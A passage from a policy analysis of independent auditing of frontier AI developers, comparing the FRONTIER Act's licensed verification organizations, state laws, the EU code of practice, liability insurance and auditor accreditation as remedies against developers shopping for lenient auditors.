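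The bill creates two kinds of review. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. But a developer that promises little could pass this audit easily, and it could weaken its framework if it publishes a justification within 30 days. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so the difficulty of the audit would depend largely on how demanding those requirements are.

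Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hide a bad report the way banks could hide a bad rating of a CDO. The developer can redact the public version to protect trade secrets, security and its "risk-prevention mechanisms". That last category could cover much of what readers would want to know, although officials can challenge excessive redactions.

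The bill's test, whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, leaves IVOs plenty of room to disagree. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% expects a loss of $10 billion and finds the risk acceptable, while one that puts it at 3% expects a loss of $30 billion and doesn't. Competent experts could easily differ by a factor of three about something that has never happened, and a developer that knew the IVOs' views in advance could hire the more optimistic one.

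The bill has some protection against this. Commerce must approve each IVO's methods and can revoke an IVO's license if a model the IVO verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO keeps its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This gives IVOs a reason to report problems, though perhaps too many, since a long list of warnings protects the license and has little downside for the IVO. Commerce can also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, much like the rechecks in Gujarat.

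Other provisions weaken the incentive to be strict. The IVO section doesn't limit how often a developer may switch IVOs, and its ban on pay that depends on results covers only the compliance auditors. Commerce could fix both through its conflict-of-interest rules. IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries that a plaintiff can prove they caused through willful misconduct.

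A bad report wouldn't automatically stop a release. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model, within 72 hours. For less urgent problems, the developer would have to explain what it will do, and the IVO would give an opinion on whether that is enough. Commerce would decide by regulation when fixes are required. If those regulations are weak, a developer with serious but not imminent problems would have little to fear from a bad report.

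### State laws and the European code

Connecticut has gone furthest among the states. Its AI law, enacted in spring 2026, creates a pilot program in which the consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that certification would help a company in court without shielding it completely. California's SB 813, which failed in the latest session, would have protected certified developers from liability if they met standards set by a private organization that the state attorney general had accredited. Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs, and the Illinois legislature has passed a bill requiring third-party audits, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

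In the voluntary programs, a company will seek certification only if the legal benefit is worth the cost, and it will prefer the easiest IVO that a court would take seriously. If certification only helps a company's defense, the injured person's lawyers can try to show that the IVO was lax, which gives the company some reason to avoid an IVO with a bad reputation. A complete shield would remove that reason. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) lists California among the governments that want mandatory audits, so the state may try again.

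The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign it. Signatories agree to test models that could pose systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. The developer chooses the evaluators. It also sets the level of risk it will accept, but must justify that level to the EU's AI Office.

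Under the code, a developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is no riskier than a comparable model already judged safe enough, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. In the second case, the developer has to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether to release the model. Both exceptions are sensible, since qualified evaluators are scarce, but they also give developers a reason to interpret "comparable" broadly or to set terms that few evaluators would accept.

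Two of the code's less prominent terms help prevent gaming. Developers may not store or analyze the evaluators' test inputs and the model's answers without permission, so a test can stay secret after its first use. Evaluators also keep control over publishing their findings. The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs broad access to a developer's records and staff, but its section on IVOs doesn't similarly protect their tests.

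### Competing verifiers or hired referees

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls the idea behind IVOs "regulatory markets". The government decides what outcomes it wants, and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. They argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do and would write rules that soon go out of date, while specialists who compete for business have a reason to keep improving their methods.

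The system's weak point is that licensed IVOs might not compete on rigor. A developer might choose the one that finds the most problems, especially if a missed problem would ruin the company, but it might also choose the one that is cheapest and least likely to delay a release. Ball compares the system to bank supervision, but evidence from banks that switched supervisors and from competing vehicle-testing stations suggests that this kind of choice can reward leniency.

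Supporters would answer by pointing to licensing. In Fathom's announcement on the FRONTIER Act, the group's chief executive describes verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The Foundation for American Innovation, which also supports the bill, emphasizes that the Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria. Licensing could work for failures that come to light quickly, but it works less well for rare catastrophes.

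Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* also concedes part of the point. It argues that participation should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, and that a competitive market suits the voluntary part of the system better than the compulsory part. This concession is significant because the FRONTIER Act uses competing IVOs for catastrophic risks.

AI developers disagree about who should choose their auditors. According to Fathom, Anthropic has called for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI would have developers retain their own auditors and have the government set only the audit methods. Fathom has an interest in this comparison because Anthropic's plan is closer to its own. Still, Anthropic's call for safeguards is evidence that a leading developer considers such shopping a real danger.

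### Making insurers care

The Institute for Law & AI argues that independent verification organizations would face a conflict of interest because developers would typically select and pay them. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but the insurer would lose its own money if it overlooked a danger.

The Institute for Law & AI has also published a post on when insurance makes people more careful, written by someone who works for an AI insurance company. Making a house fire-resistant protects the neighbors too, but the owner has too little reason to pay for their protection. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from protecting every house and may be willing to pay for the work. AI companies could be in a similar position to the homeowner if much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people.

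A developer seeking insurance can still shop around, asking five insurers for quotes and taking the lowest, which will often come from the insurer that most underestimates the risk. But insurers know this and can raise their prices to allow for it. They have much more reason to correct themselves than CDO rating agencies had, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk.

According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a more basic problem is that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist, so they can't price the risk. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security. AI insurers would need technical experts to inspect developers, so compulsory insurance might mainly change who hires the auditor. That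 would be an improvement, because an insurer wants an accurate assessment of the risk before it sets a price.

Insurance works worst for the largest catastrophes, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion and a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $100 million, so it has one-fiftieth of the proper incentive to prevent the catastrophe. The government could require insurers to hold more capital or share the risk, but no private insurer could cover the worst outcomes AI researchers worry about.

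### Who checks the auditors

Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but regulate them more closely. Their paper includes contributors from Fathom, the Institute for Law & AI and several organizations that test AI models, as well as Ball, though contributing didn't mean endorsing every claim. They propose four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly examine particular systems. Every frontier developer should meet it.
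- Level 2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a review of the company as a whole. The leading developers should reach it soon.
- Level 3 isn't technically or organizationally feasible yet.
- Level 4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and isn't feasible yet either.

Unlike the White House accord, published levels would help customers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The levels describe how closely an auditor looked rather than how safe the model is, so a company could pass a Level 1 audit and then fail a Level 2 audit without changing anything. A company might therefore prefer to stay at Level 1 unless customers or regulators insist on a higher one.

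Levels alone wouldn't stop developers from looking for auditors who interpret the same standard more generously, which accountants call opinion shopping. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that prevent it, disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They base this on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal and which inspects samples of accounting firms' work.

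People in the audit business also want rules about who qualifies. Desai recommends accreditation where appropriate, along with independent quality reviews. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The second benefit is a commercial interest, since accreditation would keep out cheaper competitors and favor firms that already have certificates. That doesn't make the argument wrong, because careful auditors do need protection from undercutting to stay careful.

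Accreditors can also approve evaluators who aren't independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff. The forum has its own independence standard, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop evaluators from worrying about whether a company will invite them back.

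*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators face attacks for their ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement in which many people fear an AI catastrophe. Such ties could make an evaluator too lenient or too alarmist, and a list of donors and former employers doesn't show which. Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. Checking the evaluators' work would therefore help more than looking for people with no ties.

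### Comparing the remedies

Assigning auditors to developers would remove the most direct reward for leniency. Suppose one of three IVOs is lenient. Developers who can choose their auditor can all hire that one every time. If officials instead draw an IVO at random every six months, a developer has only about a 1% chance of getting the lenient one four times in a row.

Random assignment would be difficult because there are few qualified auditors, and an expert on biological risk can't replace an expert on hacking. Someone also has to run the draw, and a government could use it to punish a company it dislikes. A lottery within each specialty, run under published rules, would reduce both problems. Officials could also start by assigning only the repeat assessments. The FRONTIER Act already lets Commerce order one from "a licensed IVO", which doesn't have to be the one the developer retained.

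Central payment is easier to arrange, since developers could pay into a common fund, but it has little effect if they still choose the auditors. An auditor that earns a fixed $2 million a year and expects to keep a client for five years risks losing $8 million in future fees if its first-year report is unwelcome. The loss is the same whether the client or a fund pays. Banning pay that depends on results doesn't address this, because a lenient auditor is rewarded with the next contract. A common fund is useful mainly for paying assigned auditors, or in combination with rules that limit a developer's power to dismiss its auditor.

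If developers had to disclose every result, they would gain nothing by testing many times and publishing the best score. But they might test less, because each additional test could only embarrass them, and detailed reports might help attackers. Governments could address the first problem by requiring a minimum set of tests, and the second by letting developers send the details to officials in confidence.

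The FRONTIER Act partly does this by requiring developers to report the result of each catastrophic-risk assessment carried out under their frameworks. A developer could still run exploratory tests outside its framework without reporting them, or ask several IVOs for informal opinions before hiring one. Registering tests before they begin would close the first loophole. To close the second, lawmakers could copy the rule that American public companies must announce a change of auditor and disclose recent disagreements with the former auditor.

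Held-out tests would protect against gaming even if developers knew who was testing them. But outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes, and many published benchmarks have had serious ones. A developer that fails a secret test also can't easily dispute the result. Evaluators could let a second team inspect the test in confidence, then publish it once they stop using it. Held-out tests would then be expensive, because each published test would need a replacement that differs in more than wording.

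Another option is a common minimum with varied tests above it. Fathom says the FRONTIER Act does this by setting one public standard and letting IVOs develop their own methods. The minimum guards against the worst auditors, and different methods are less likely to share the same blind spots. However, a developer that chooses only one IVO faces only one set of methods, so the variety gives the developer a choice more than it protects the public. The bill's standard is also broad, so even the minimum leaves a lot to the IVO's judgment. Officials could address both problems by specifying some tests that every IVO must run and having a second evaluator, which the developer didn't choose, apply a different method to the most serious risks. This would require two assessments instead of one, and the industry already objects to what *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the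 Washington Examiner, calls an "aggressive auditing regime".

A single harmonized standard would be cheaper and would leave developers no easier standard to choose. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promotes the FRONTIER Act as a "single, clear national standard", but this means one set of legal duties, and IVOs could still use different tests. If they all used the same tests, every developer would have the same target and every evaluator would make the same errors. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so shared tests would also be hard to keep current. A central body could change the questions every year and keep them secret until the day of the test, but developers might still learn what to expect, as teachers in Texas did even though the state wrote new questions every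 year.
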